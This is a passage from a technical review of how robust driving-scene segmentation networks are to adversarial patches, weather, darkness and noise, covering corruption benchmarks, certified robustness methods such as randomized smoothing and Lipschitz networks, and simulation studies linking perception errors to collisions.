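A patch made for one network hardly affected the others, lowering their mIoU by at most 0.23 percentage points more than random noise did. This held even within the PIDNet family, whose three members differ mainly in size. An attacker would therefore need the weights of the network in the vehicle, or a very good copy of that network. One patch would also be unlikely to disrupt two different networks in the same vehicle.

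This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Shekhar and colleagues trained each patch against a single network and did not try to make it work on others. Their stated next goal is to make patches that fool several networks at once. *OmniPatch* (2026) pursues the same aim with a patch designed to affect both transformers and convolutional networks. The method uses a transformer in place of the unknown target network and puts the patch where that transformer's labels are least certain.

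Work on perturbations of the whole image has taken the same direction. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks transfer poorly because they rely too much on features peculiar to the network they were made for. Their method hides random parts of the image while it computes the perturbation, so that the perturbation relies less on any one part. On Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, they report that the success rate on unfamiliar networks was on average 8.55% higher than with the best earlier methods. A safety argument that depends on the attacker not knowing the network would have to be tested against attacks built to transfer, and retested as those attacks improve.

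## Experiments with weather, darkness, blur and noise

Researchers test networks against natural disturbances either by adding artificial corruptions to ordinary images or by photographing streets at night and in actual bad weather.

Artificial corruption lets a tester compare clean and corrupted versions of the same scene, so any new errors must come from the corruption. The tester can also raise the severity step by step and reuse the original labels. But simulated fog may not be much like real fog, so the results may not apply to real fog. Photographs taken in real fog avoid that problem, but they show different streets and traffic, so a low score may partly reflect harder scenes. The tester also can't control how thick the real fog is.

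### Artificial corruptions

Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, trained networks on clean images and tested them with 19 corruptions, most of them at five levels of severity. The table shows the mIoU on Cityscapes for two versions of DeepLabv3+, one built on the large Xception-71 and the other on MobileNetV2, which Cheng and colleagues also used in their demonstration. The figures are averages over the severity levels, or over only the three mildest for noise.

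| Corruption | Xception-71 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 72.0% |
| Realistic lens blur | 76.4% | 70.5% |
| Brightness | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Motion blur | 64.1% | 53.5% |
| Fog | 64.1% | 47.4% |
| Defocus blur | 60.9% | 49.0% |
| Realistic camera noise | 50.2% | 26.9% |
| JPEG compression | 40.2% | 27.2% |
| Frost | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| Snow | 18.8% | 13.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9% | 6.4% |

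Corruptions that destroy texture, such as noise, snow and frost, tend to do the most damage. The realism of the corruption also matters. Gaussian noise is equally strong everywhere, while Kamann and Rother's camera noise is stronger in dark areas, as in real cameras. The larger network scores 15% with Gaussian noise and 50% with camera noise, although the severity levels may not be equivalent. Blur calculated from a simulated lens lowers its score by only about two points.

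Performance on clean images does not reliably predict these results. GSCNN had the highest score on clean images of the networks tested, 80.9%, and also did best in artificial fog. With Gaussian noise, its score fell to 5.5%, below even that of the small MobileNetV2 version.

### Real fog, night, rain and snow

The main collection of real images is *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021). It contains 4,006 labelled images from Switzerland, about a thousand for each of the four conditions. The team kept only the parts of its recordings in which the condition was intense, so the results apply to dense fog rather than an average foggy day. The table gives the mIoU of two networks, each trained either on Cityscapes or on ACDC.

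| Network and training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | 45.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 41.6% |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% | 35.3% |
| DeepLabv3+, ACDC | 69.1% | 60.9% | 74.1% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| HRNet, ACDC | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 75.0% |

HRNet scores 80.4% on Cityscapes itself, so it loses more than half of its score in bad weather and darkness. Training on 1,600 ACDC images recovers most of the loss. A version trained on both collections reached 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so it improved in bad weather without getting worse on clear days. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from unfamiliar images rather than from missing information. However, the gain may not carry over to other countries. In *IDD-AW*'s tests, a network trained on ACDC scored 75% on ACDC but only 48% on images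 of bad weather in India.

### Do artificial corruptions predict real results?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks trained on Cityscapes with both artificially corrupted images and real images from ACDC. Across the networks, the average score over 15 artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the ACDC score. The correlation was 0.867 between artificial and real snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between the brightness corruption and real night images.

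For fog and darkness, the results do not justify their conclusion that artificial corruptions can replace the collection of real images. A correlation of 0.349 means that scores in artificial fog account for only about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog. One likely reason is that the standard fog program ignores distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects and leaves near ones fairly clear. The standard brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it is unsurprisingly a poor predictor of how networks perform at night.

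Even a high correlation shows only which networks do better, not how well they do. The larger DeepLabv3+ in Kamann and Rother's study scored 19% in artificial snow and 64% in artificial fog. Sakaridis and colleagues tested a DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes, which scored 42% in real snow and 46% in real fog. Differences between the two studies' networks are unlikely to explain gaps of around 20 points in opposite directions. Artificial corruptions are useful for comparing networks, but an acceptance test also needs real images because it depends on the actual error level.

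### Current results

Recent scores on ACDC depend heavily on the network's training data. *LiDSeg*, which is designed for efficiency, reaches 75.07% after training on ACDC's labels, about the same as the much heavier HRNet scored in 2021. Night is still the hardest condition. *Semantic Prism* (2026) compares networks trained only on Cityscapes and lists 46.5% for a small SegFormer and 49.7% for a small Mask2Former on ACDC's validation images.

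Large pretrained networks cope much better with unfamiliar conditions. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports a contest whose test images included ACDC images and Cityscapes scenes with artificial raindrops or lens flare. Among networks trained for segmentation only on Cityscapes, the highest mIoU was 78.2%, from a network built on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The organisers' baselines reached 65% to 67%. A small network of the same type as the winner reached 66.5% with DINOv2's pretraining and 44.9% with conventional pretraining.

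Some later work uses DINOv3 instead. *ICM* (2026) adapts a DINOv3-based network from Cityscapes to ACDC without using ACDC's labels, and reports a gain of more than 1.9 points over earlier methods of this kind.

A planner could tolerate more errors if the network reliably assigned low confidence to its wrong labels. But for the network with the best mIoU in the contest, a confidence threshold that keeps 95% of the correct pixels also keeps 64% of the wrong ones. With a simpler output stage, the figure falls to 38%, which is still high.

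### Where the errors fall

None of these studies measures error density, but some describe where the errors are. The example pictures in *Semantic Prism* show errors near faint boundaries, on thin structures and in areas degraded by weather or darkness. Kamann and Rother report that under blur, networks miss distant people or confuse them with riders.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, looked for false alarms in ordinary and bad-weather images. They cut out each region that a network had labelled as a person or bicycle and used a general object detector to check whether the object was there. Many false alarms formed groups of similar-looking regions, which suggests a recurring weakness. The method cannot measure how common these grouped errors are compared with scattered ones, because it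 starts from whole regions and ignores missed people.

Isolated wrong pixels are probably rare, even when the noise affects each pixel separately. The simpler DINOv2 networks in the contest compute one set of class scores for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels and interpolate between patches. If a single patch is wrong, and the wrong class wins there by the same margin as the right class wins in the surrounding patches, the interpolation produces a blob of roughly 160 wrong pixels. That blob is slightly too small to fail the density test at k_safe = 20 and α = 0.5, but two wrong patches side by side would fail it.

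### Similar mIoU, different errors

The class scores on ACDC give a better idea of what the density test would find. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ for each condition, with these results:

| Condition | mIoU | Road | Sidewalk | Person | Bicycle | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 68.7% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 53.5% | 40.1% | 98.2% |
| Night | 59.2% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 67.4% | 49.8% | 84.2% |
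| Rain | 73.5% | 92.8% | 77.4% | 70.8% | 66.1% | 98.6% |
| Snow | 70.5% | 91.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 69.4% | 97.6% |

Night has the lowest mIoU, much lower than fog, but it has the best score for road and scores well above fog for people. Some of the errors at night are in the sky, mostly outside the critical region that Cheng and colleagues used, so a test restricted to that region might rank night and fog differently.

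mIoU is almost the same in fog and snow, but the errors differ. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the low scores for road and sidewalk in snow to snow cover, which makes the two look alike. Fog lowers the scores for people and bicycles most, probably because distant ones are both small and faint.

Snowy roads have too many wrong pixels for inaccurate outlines alone to explain. If the true and predicted road together cover a third of an ACDC image, or about 690,000 pixels, an IoU of 91.9% means about 56,000 wrong pixels. If the road's outline is 5,000 pixels long, a border tolerance of one pixel on each side would exclude at most 10,000 of them. Many of the rest probably form solid areas where the network has confused road with sidewalk, and these would fail the density test.

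At the same settings, a missed person less than 12 pixels wide does not fail the test, just as a missed thin post does not, so a foggy image with a missed person could easily pass. The test would therefore tend to catch the errors typical of snow but overlook some of those typical of fog, even though the mIoU is similar. Many foggy images might still fail because of errors on the road, where the same calculation gives about 43,000 wrong pixels. But to detect missed distant pedestrians in fog, a tester has to choose a smaller or narrower window.

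This is a prediction from class averages, and the scenes also differ between conditions. A cleaner check would compare motion blur with artificial fog, because the larger DeepLabv3+ scored 64.1% under both on the same Cityscapes scenes. For each image, the tester would record the highest error density, the largest failing window, and the shares of wrong pixels along outlines, in small clusters and on entirely missed objects. If blur mainly shifts outlines by a few pixels, blurred images should pass more often than foggy ones.

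Repeating these measurements on ACDC would need no new labels, because the labels for its 406 validation images are public. Each condition has about 100 images, so the failure rates would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to detect a large difference.

### When the annotator cannot see either

People also struggle to label these images, so the ACDC annotators worked in two stages. They first labelled only what they could identify with certainty from the image alone, then added and corrected labels using the surrounding video and a photograph of the same place in clear weather. About 85% of the pixels kept their original label, 7.5% received a new or different one, and 7.5% remained unlabelled.

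If the density test counts the pixels labelled only with this extra help, it can fail a network for not recognising something that a careful person could not recognise either, but if it leaves them out, a network can pass while missing a pedestrian in the dark. Vu and colleagues leave out pixels that are too uncertain, such as those behind the brightest part of a lens flare. This is reasonable for comparing networks, but it makes their scores not directly comparable with the usual ACDC scores.

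A test for accepting a vehicle should count the pixels where the camera fails to show a pedestrian, because the pedestrian is still there. A better network may not fix such a failure, so the vehicle may need a lower speed or another sensor.

How a score treats pixels that the annotators found unclear matters most at night. Sakaridis and colleagues also used a score that rewards a network for marking these pixels as uncertain. If DeepLabv3+ marked them perfectly, its score would rise from 59.2% to 67.1% at night, but only from 73.5% to 75.0% in rain. The gap between the two conditions would shrink by nearly half, because the network would no longer have to label those pixels.

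Labels can also be wrong. Sakaridis and colleagues found severe labelling errors in the bad-weather images of BDD100K, a large American driving dataset whose annotators labelled these images with the same procedure they used for clear days. At the demonstration's settings, a mislabelled block of 17 by 17 pixels is enough to fail a correct segmentation, because 15 by 15 pixels still count as wrong after the border tolerance. The density test identifies the window that failed, so a second annotator can check the labels there before the tester blames the network.

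### Disturbances that last

A single image also doesn't show how long an error lasts. The ACDC camera recorded 30 frames per second, but the labelled images from any one recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. This spacing gives a good variety of scenes, but the labelled images don't show whether the network misses a pedestrian for one frame or several seconds.

Suppose a disturbance makes 10% of frames fail. If the failures are independent, as they might be with random sensor noise, the chance that ten given consecutive frames all fail is one in ten billion. If a fog bank or a raindrop on the lens causes the failures, the chance could be close to one in ten.

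To measure this, a tester needs labels for consecutive frames. An ACDC image took 3.3 hours to label on average, so one second of video would take about 100 hours at the same pace. Simulated video avoids this work because the simulator supplies exact labels, including for objects that fog or darkness hides. The tester could then record how long each failing window persists, although the result would again depend on how realistic the simulated weather is.

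## Mathematical guarantees on the errors a perturbation can cause

An attack gives a lower bound on the number of errors the worst permitted perturbation can cause. A certificate gives an upper bound, by proving that no perturbation within the budget can cause more than a certain number. Suppose a 20-by-20 window fails when 200 of its pixels are wrong, and an attack makes 170 wrong. If a certificate proves an upper bound of 190, the window passes under every permitted perturbation. If the bound is 230, we don't know whether the window can fail until someone finds a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

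Some verification software can prove such limits with certainty by analysing a network's weights, but only for small networks. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, tried two of these tools on segmentation networks with 5 to 15 million parameters. Both used up the machine's 512 GB of memory. The methods that work on street scenes have a looser limit, a small chance of being wrong, or a weaker kind of guarantee.

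### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, segments each copy with the network, and gives each pixel the class it receives most often. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 is heavy noise, equal to about 64 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

A small perturbation cannot swing such a vote by much, because the noisy copies of the original image and those of the perturbed one largely overlap. If a class wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, then after a perturbation δ its share is at least

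$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The class keeps its majority while this share is above one half, which means up to a radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, the radius is 0.17. A perturbation with a norm of 0.1 could lower the share from 75% to 61% at worst. The argument works for any network.

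*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) adapted this to segmentation with a method called SegCertify, which addresses two problems. First, a guarantee for the whole image fails if a single pixel is unstable, so SegCertify withholds the label from any pixel whose winning class cannot be shown to reach a share τ. Second, the software can only estimate each share from a sample, and errors accumulate over many pixels. If each estimate had a 0.1% chance of being too high, a full-size Cityscapes image could contain about 2,000 false guarantees. SegCertify therefore applies a stricter statistical test, which keeps the chance of even one false guarantee in the image to 0.1%. With 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75, the simplest form of this test requires at least 98 copies to agree.

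On full-size Cityscapes images, an ordinary HRNet labelled 97% of the pixels correctly, and a version trained on noisy images labelled 91% correctly. With the noise-trained version, SegCertify guaranteed an accuracy of 88% at a radius of 0.17. It withheld 11% of the labels, many of them for pixels that the model had mislabelled or that the benchmark ignores. Doubling the noise doubled the radius to 0.34 but reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 34%. Shrinking the images first removes some of the noise. With images shrunk to a quarter of their width and height, the guaranteed accuracy was 77% at a radius of 0.82, but the mIoU was only 38%.

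Fischer and colleagues found that the missing labels occur mostly where classes meet. A pixel without a label gives a planner no class to use, so a density test has to count it as wrong. A ten-pixel-wide strip of missing labels along the side of a car would fill half of a 20-pixel window, and the image would fail at α = 0.5. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces the number of missing labels by falling back on broader classes. That method would suit a planner that only needs to identify something as a vehicle.

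The guarantee covers the vote, not the network itself, so the vehicle would have to run the vote on every image. SegCertify took 93 seconds per full-size image in these tests, compared with half a second for one ordinary segmentation. The proof also guarantees only that the same class wins, and its share of the vote on the perturbed image may be barely above one half. A vehicle that applied the threshold τ again could therefore end up with no label, but not with a different one.

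SegCertify assumes that the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on each pixel separately, although the same perturbation has to work for the whole image. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) account for this in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, and their guarantee is always at least as strong as SegCertify's. They add less noise near the pixels they are labelling and more noise farther away, then calculate how many labels an attacker could change at once with a shared budget. The guarantee improves when pixels depend on different parts of the image, so the improvement would probably be smaller within a single window, where all the pixels depend on much the same part. The method is also slow, taking about 20 minutes per Cityscapes image.

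### Networks that cannot amplify a change

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid the vote by building the guarantee into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than L times that amount. Computing the exact constant of an ordinary network is impractical, so they constrain every layer so that it cannot amplify a change. The whole network then cannot amplify one either, and L is 1.

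Their calculation begins with a radius for each pixel. Let s₁ be the highest class score at a correctly labelled pixel and s₂ the second highest. The label can only change if the scores move until s₂ catches up. The cheapest way, measured by the L2 norm, is to lower s₁ by half the gap and raise s₂ by the other half, which is a change of (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The perturbation of the image must therefore have a norm of at least

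$$r = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Cheng and colleagues define, for each pixel, the smallest perturbation that changes its label. The radius is a proven lower limit on the size of that perturbation. With L = 1 and scores of 0.90 and 0.83, the radius is about 0.05. A pixel that is already wrong has a radius of 0.

To flip several pixels at once, the attacker has to change several separate sets of scores. The squares of these changes add up, so a budget Δ can flip n pixels only if

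$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \dots + r_n^2 \le \Delta^2$$

The largest possible number of errors is now easy to find. The software sorts the pixels by radius, starts with the smallest and adds up the squares until the next one would exceed Δ². Here is an invented case with six pixels, one of which is already wrong:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
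| Running total of squares | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0025 | 0.0061 | 0.0125 | 0.0525 |

For a budget of 0.1, Δ² is 0.01, so at most four pixels can be wrong and the certified accuracy is 2/6, or 33%. Judging each pixel separately would give a weaker result, because five of the radii are below 0.1.

The same sorted list also gives the smallest budget that could produce n errors, which is the square root of the running total at pixel n. In the table, an attacker who wants five wrong pixels needs a budget of at least √0.0125, or about 0.11.

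This limit is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can produce any pattern of score changes with a total norm of up to LΔ, but many of these patterns do not correspond to any image within the budget. When Massena and colleagues attacked their networks on photographs of pets, accuracy stayed above the certified value, and the gap grew with the budget. Part of that gap may be due to weak attacks, so the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified value and the accuracy measured under attack.

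### Results on Cityscapes

Massena and colleagues compared their method with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, counting missing labels as errors. The number of passes is how many times the network processed each image.

| Budget | Method | Passes | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.80% | About 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
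| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.34% | About 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

SegCertify's reported result is better at a budget of 0.17 than at 0.1 only because it used more passes at 0.17. A certificate for 0.17 also covers every perturbation up to 0.1, so a fair comparison at 0.1 should credit SegCertify with at least 84.84%. Its lead over the Lipschitz network is then about 3 percentage points at 0.1 and 7.5 at 0.17. However, SegCertify takes roughly 600 times as long, and its guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being false, whereas the Lipschitz guarantee is certain. The SegCertify results also come from 100 images, while the others come from the whole test set.

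Much of SegCertify's lead probably comes from being able to use a better network. When Massena and colleagues ran both methods on the pet photographs with the same Lipschitz network, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to give the stronger guarantee.

The constraint on the layers lowers accuracy even without an attack. On Cityscapes, a Lipschitz network trained for accuracy alone reached 92.07% accuracy and an mIoU of 51.80%, while an ordinary network of the same design reached 94.41% and 64.55%. But the Lipschitz network's score gaps were too small to certify much. For the results in the table, Massena and colleagues trained the network for larger gaps, which lowered its accuracy somewhat further.

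The guarantee for people is much weaker than the certified accuracy of 81.80%. Massena and colleagues also calculated the lowest IoU that an attacker could force on the class "person" by erasing correct person pixels, creating false ones, or both. The IoU is 47% without a perturbation, and the guaranteed value falls to 32% at a budget of 0.01, 11% at 0.05 and 4% at 0.1. These are lower bounds, not the results of attacks, so the real damage may be much smaller. Still, the network can have a certified accuracy above 80% at a budget that leaves almost no guarantee that it will find a pedestrian.

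### Conformal reachability

Hashemi and colleagues study how random perturbations affect segmentation. They choose a set of permitted perturbations and a probability distribution over it, then segment a large random sample of perturbed versions of one image. They use the results to set an interval for each class score at each pixel, wide enough that all the scores fall within their intervals for nearly all further draws.

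Conformal inference, the statistical method behind this, relies on comparing draws from the same distribution. For each perturbed image, the software computes one number measuring how far the scores stray from their averages. With 8,000 such numbers, a new one is very unlikely to exceed the second largest. More precisely, with 99.7% confidence, a new perturbation has at least a 99.9% probability of staying within the intervals. The confidence is below 100% because the sample could be unrepresentative.

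A pixel is robust if the lowest possible score of its current class is above the highest possible score of every other class. It is non-robust if another class meets this condition instead, and its status is unknown if the ranges of possible scores overlap.

Intervals that cover every score at once tend to be too wide. Hashemi and colleagues narrow them by first enclosing a sample of outputs in a geometric shape, then applying the statistics only to how far new outputs fall outside it. They tested this method on a driving scene with perturbations that darkened about 41,000 pixels. Of a million further random perturbations, about three produced outputs outside the intervals, far fewer than the thousand the guarantee allows.

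On Cityscapes, a simpler version without the shape did about as well. It used 921 samples and a guaranteed probability of 99%, and took three and a half minutes per image. For perturbations with a norm up to 0.17, it left 0.06% of the pixels without a guarantee, compared with 7% for SegCertify and 5% for the version with broader classes. For norms up to 0.82, the shares were 0.08%, 39% and 28%, respectively.

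Those percentages measure different things, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. SegCertify covers every perturbation within the radius, including the one an attacker would choose, while their guarantee covers a randomly drawn perturbation. The difference is large for an image with 6.3 million values. A typical random perturbation with a norm of 0.17 changes each value by less than a fiftieth of a brightness step, so few labels are likely to change. The harmful perturbations could all belong to the 1% that the guarantee leaves out. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a stronger form of conformal inference that would allow for other distributions, but leave it to future work.

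A guarantee about randomly drawn perturbations suits natural disturbances better than a worst-case guarantee does, because the failure-rate rule for natural disturbances is also based on how often an image fails. However, drawing uniformly from tiny pixel changes does not realistically model disturbances such as rain.

### A certificate for error density

None of these papers certifies error density, but Massena and colleagues' calculation works for any set of pixels, including a window. The certificate below is derived from theirs and does not appear in the sources.

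For a window W, let e(W) be the number of pixels that count as wrong before the perturbation. Sort the other pixels by radius, so that r₍₁₎ is the smallest. With a budget Δ, the number of errors in the window cannot exceed

$$N_\Delta(W) = e(W) + \max\Big\{ n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{(i)}^2 \le \Delta^2 \Big\}$$

The image passes if N_Δ(W) is below αk² for every window W of side k ≥ k_safe. No perturbation within the budget can then bring any of these windows to the density threshold.

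To account for tolerated errors, the tester omits void pixels and pixels outside the critical region from the list. On the edge of an object, the tester should compute the radius from the gap between the highest score and the best score of any class that the 3-by-3 rule would not accept.

Take again the 20-by-20 window that contains 150 errors and has a margin of 50 at α = 0.5. If each of the other 250 pixels has a radius of 0.05, the 50 extra errors require a budget of at least

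$$\sqrt{50 \times 0.05^2} \approx 0.35$$

The certificate therefore holds for this window at every budget below 0.35. At a budget of 0.1, the attacker could add at most four errors. A per-pixel certificate would have to allow for all 250 pixels flipping, because 0.05 is less than 0.1.

The tester can still skip window sizes. A larger window contains all the existing errors of any smaller window inside it, and any set of pixels that the budget can flip in the smaller window can also be flipped in the larger one. The limit N_Δ therefore cannot fall as a window grows, so the earlier search works unchanged if C is the highest N_Δ at the current window size.

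Each window takes longer to check because the software now has to sort the radii, rather than just use a table of running error totals. One shortcut is to round every radius down to one of ten levels and keep a table of running totals for each level. Rounding down underestimates the perturbation needed for a flip, so the certificate remains valid but is slightly more pessimistic.

Real windows may have much smaller radii than 0.05. Suppose an image contains 10,000 correctly labelled person pixels and a budget of 0.1 could flip 9,000 of them according to the calculation, which would roughly match the collapse of the guaranteed IoU for "person". The radii of those pixels then average about 0.001, and a window on a pedestrian that starts with no errors could fail at a budget of about 0.015. Because the IoU is 47% before any perturbation, some windows on people would probably fail without an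 attack.

SegCertify gives a density certificate more directly. Its guarantee covers all the labelled pixels at once, so the tester counts the wrong and missing labels in each window. If every window stays below α, the image passes for every perturbation within the radius. With conformal reachability, the tester counts the pixels in each window that are wrong, unknown or non-robust. If every window stays below α, the image passes for at least the guaranteed share of random perturbations.

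The Lipschitz calculation may be fast enough to run in a moving vehicle. Massena and colleagues describe a version that needs no ground truth and gives an upper limit on how many labels in a chosen area a perturbation could change. It measures stability, not correctness, so if the network confidently labels a pedestrian as road, those pixels have large radii and the area looks very safe.

### How small the certified budgets are

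Attack experiments usually allow every value to change by 8/255, while the certificates above use L2 budgets such as 0.1. To compare them, consider an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with three colours, which has about 3.1 million values. If every value changes by 8/255, the L2 norm is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3 \times 1024^2} \approx 56$$

This is more than 500 times the certified budget of 0.1. The table compares the two budgets with the norms of some other changes, calculated the same way for this image size.

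| Change or budget | L2 norm |
|---|---|
| Certified budget of the Lipschitz network | 0.1 |
| SegCertify's radius with 77% certified accuracy | 0.82 |
| Every value changes by a quarter of a step | 1.7 |
| Rounding every value to a whole step | About 2 |
| Every value changes by 8 steps | 56 |
| Low sun brightens every value by 30 steps | 209 |

When a camera stores brightness as whole numbers, the rounding alone changes the image by about 20 times the certified budget of 0.1. In an image file with whole-number values, that budget lets an attacker change about 650 of the 3.1 million values by one step each. An attacker who alters the decimal values instead can spread the budget evenly, but each value then changes by about a seventieth of a step, far less than the quarter of a step at which attacks on ordinary networks already succeed.

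The gap is narrower for smaller images. At 128 by 128 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a norm of 7, which is 70 times the certified budget. But at that resolution, a density test with 20-pixel windows can miss a whole pedestrian at 50 m, so the stronger certificate would apply to a much weaker requirement.

These certificates also do not cover printed patches, but Schuchardt and colleagues mention separate work that certifies segmentation against patches one pixel at a time.

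Guarantees against natural disturbances should probably cover a range of the disturbance itself, such as brightness, rather than a larger norm budget. Brightening a frame by 30 steps changes every pixel value, but a single number describes the change. Fischer and colleagues point out that smoothing can use random transformations, such as rotations, instead of random noise, and the guarantee then covers a range of angles rather than a norm. A similar certificate for a range of brightness would be far more useful to a driving test than an L2 radius of 0.1. Fog and snow are harder because a proof needs a formula or simulator to describe them.

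## What perception errors do to driving: simulation, road tests and incidents

A density limit helps safety only if images that fail it tend to lead to worse driving than images that pass. No published experiment seems to test this directly. The closest evidence concerns either object detectors or networks that turn camera images straight into steering commands or a planned path.

### Crashes from small errors

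Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for errors that look minor on standard scores but still cause a collision. They used two planners and five scenarios in the simulator CARLA, including a left turn across oncoming traffic. They changed the list of cars that the planner received, by shifting or rotating a car slightly or leaving it out, without altering any camera images.

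The search starts with a large error and shrinks it. It first hides one car for the whole run. If the self-driving vehicle crashes, the search shortens the gap in detections from both ends until the planner only just fails. It then restores some of the missing detections with small errors in position and orientation. It keeps a change only if the perception score rises and the vehicle still crashes.

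The score was the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines how well a detector finds objects with how accurately it places the boxes. Detections in the resulting crashes had an NDS between 0.78 and 0.98, and most were above the 99th percentile of a leading detector's scores on real driving data. In the left turn, one missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of 6 cm were enough to cause a crash.

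These errors have to fit the situation precisely to cause a crash. When Sadeghi and colleagues varied them at random, crashes soon became much rarer, while the scores fell more slowly. One sequence of errors can therefore cause a crash when another with almost the same score does not. They had already tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical errors per scenario caused no collisions. That result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, so it does not rule out the crashes they found later. But they put the errors directly into the planner's input, and it is unclear whether any real scene would produce the same combination.

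The same search could test a density threshold. The tester would look for the sequence of segmentation errors with the lowest density that still causes a crash:

$$\alpha^* = \min_{e \,\text{causes a crash}} \; \max_t \; \rho_{\max}(e_t)$$

Here e_t is the map of wrong pixels in frame t, and ρ_max is its highest error density. This adaptation is not in the paper. Every crash the search finds gives an upper limit on α\*, so a crash at ρ_max = 0.3 would show that α = 0.5 is too high for that planner. A search that finds no crash proves little, just as a failed attack does. The 9 cm post that the test misses would be a good first case for the search.

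### Average scores predict average driving

Across many routes, better detection is associated with better driving. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in CARLA on 36 routes of about 1.5 km each. All the detectors fed the same tracker and planner. The table shows how strongly each offline score correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

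| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Shift in the path's final point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Average precision measures how many objects a detector finds and how few false detections it makes. Weighting it towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, but lowered its correlation with the driving score. This lends some support to the distance-weighted scores proposed for segmentation.

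The ranking of these scores is uncertain. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95. The 16 detectors also come from only eight designs, each saved halfway through training and again at the end. This probably widens the range of quality and makes the correlations higher than they would be among finished detectors. Schreier and colleagues also caution that they used only one planner.

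Surprisingly, the two measures based on the planner did worst. They compare the path planned from the detector's output with the path planned from the true objects. This may be because a half-metre shift counts the same whether it takes the vehicle towards a pedestrian or away from one. A tester who runs a planner on a faulty segmentation should therefore check how close the vehicle comes to other road users, as well as how far its path moves.

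The two 2023 studies are compatible, because a score averaged over 36 routes can predict the average number of collisions without revealing the one sequence of errors that causes a crash. Researchers have since tried to estimate the severity of individual errors and have moved disturbance tests onto real roads.

### How hard the vehicle would have to brake

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* converts each missed object into the braking it would require. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

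$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}$$

where Δv is the speed at which the vehicle is closing in, R is the distance and t_r is the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. The paper's full version also allows for an object that speeds up or brakes. The maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the highest value of a while the object remains undetected. An MDR below 2 m/s² counts as safe, 4 to 6 as critical, and anything above 6 as imminent danger.

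If a car travelling at 50 km/h first detects a pedestrian standing in its path at 30 m, it has to brake at 3.7 m/s². If it detects them only at 20 m, it has to brake at 6.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. The car covers those 10 m in 0.7 seconds. On the camera with a focal length of 2,300 pixels, an entirely missed adult produces a solid block of wrong pixels at both distances, so the image fails the density test in both cases. The tester needs to know the distance and how long the miss lasts to tell them apart.

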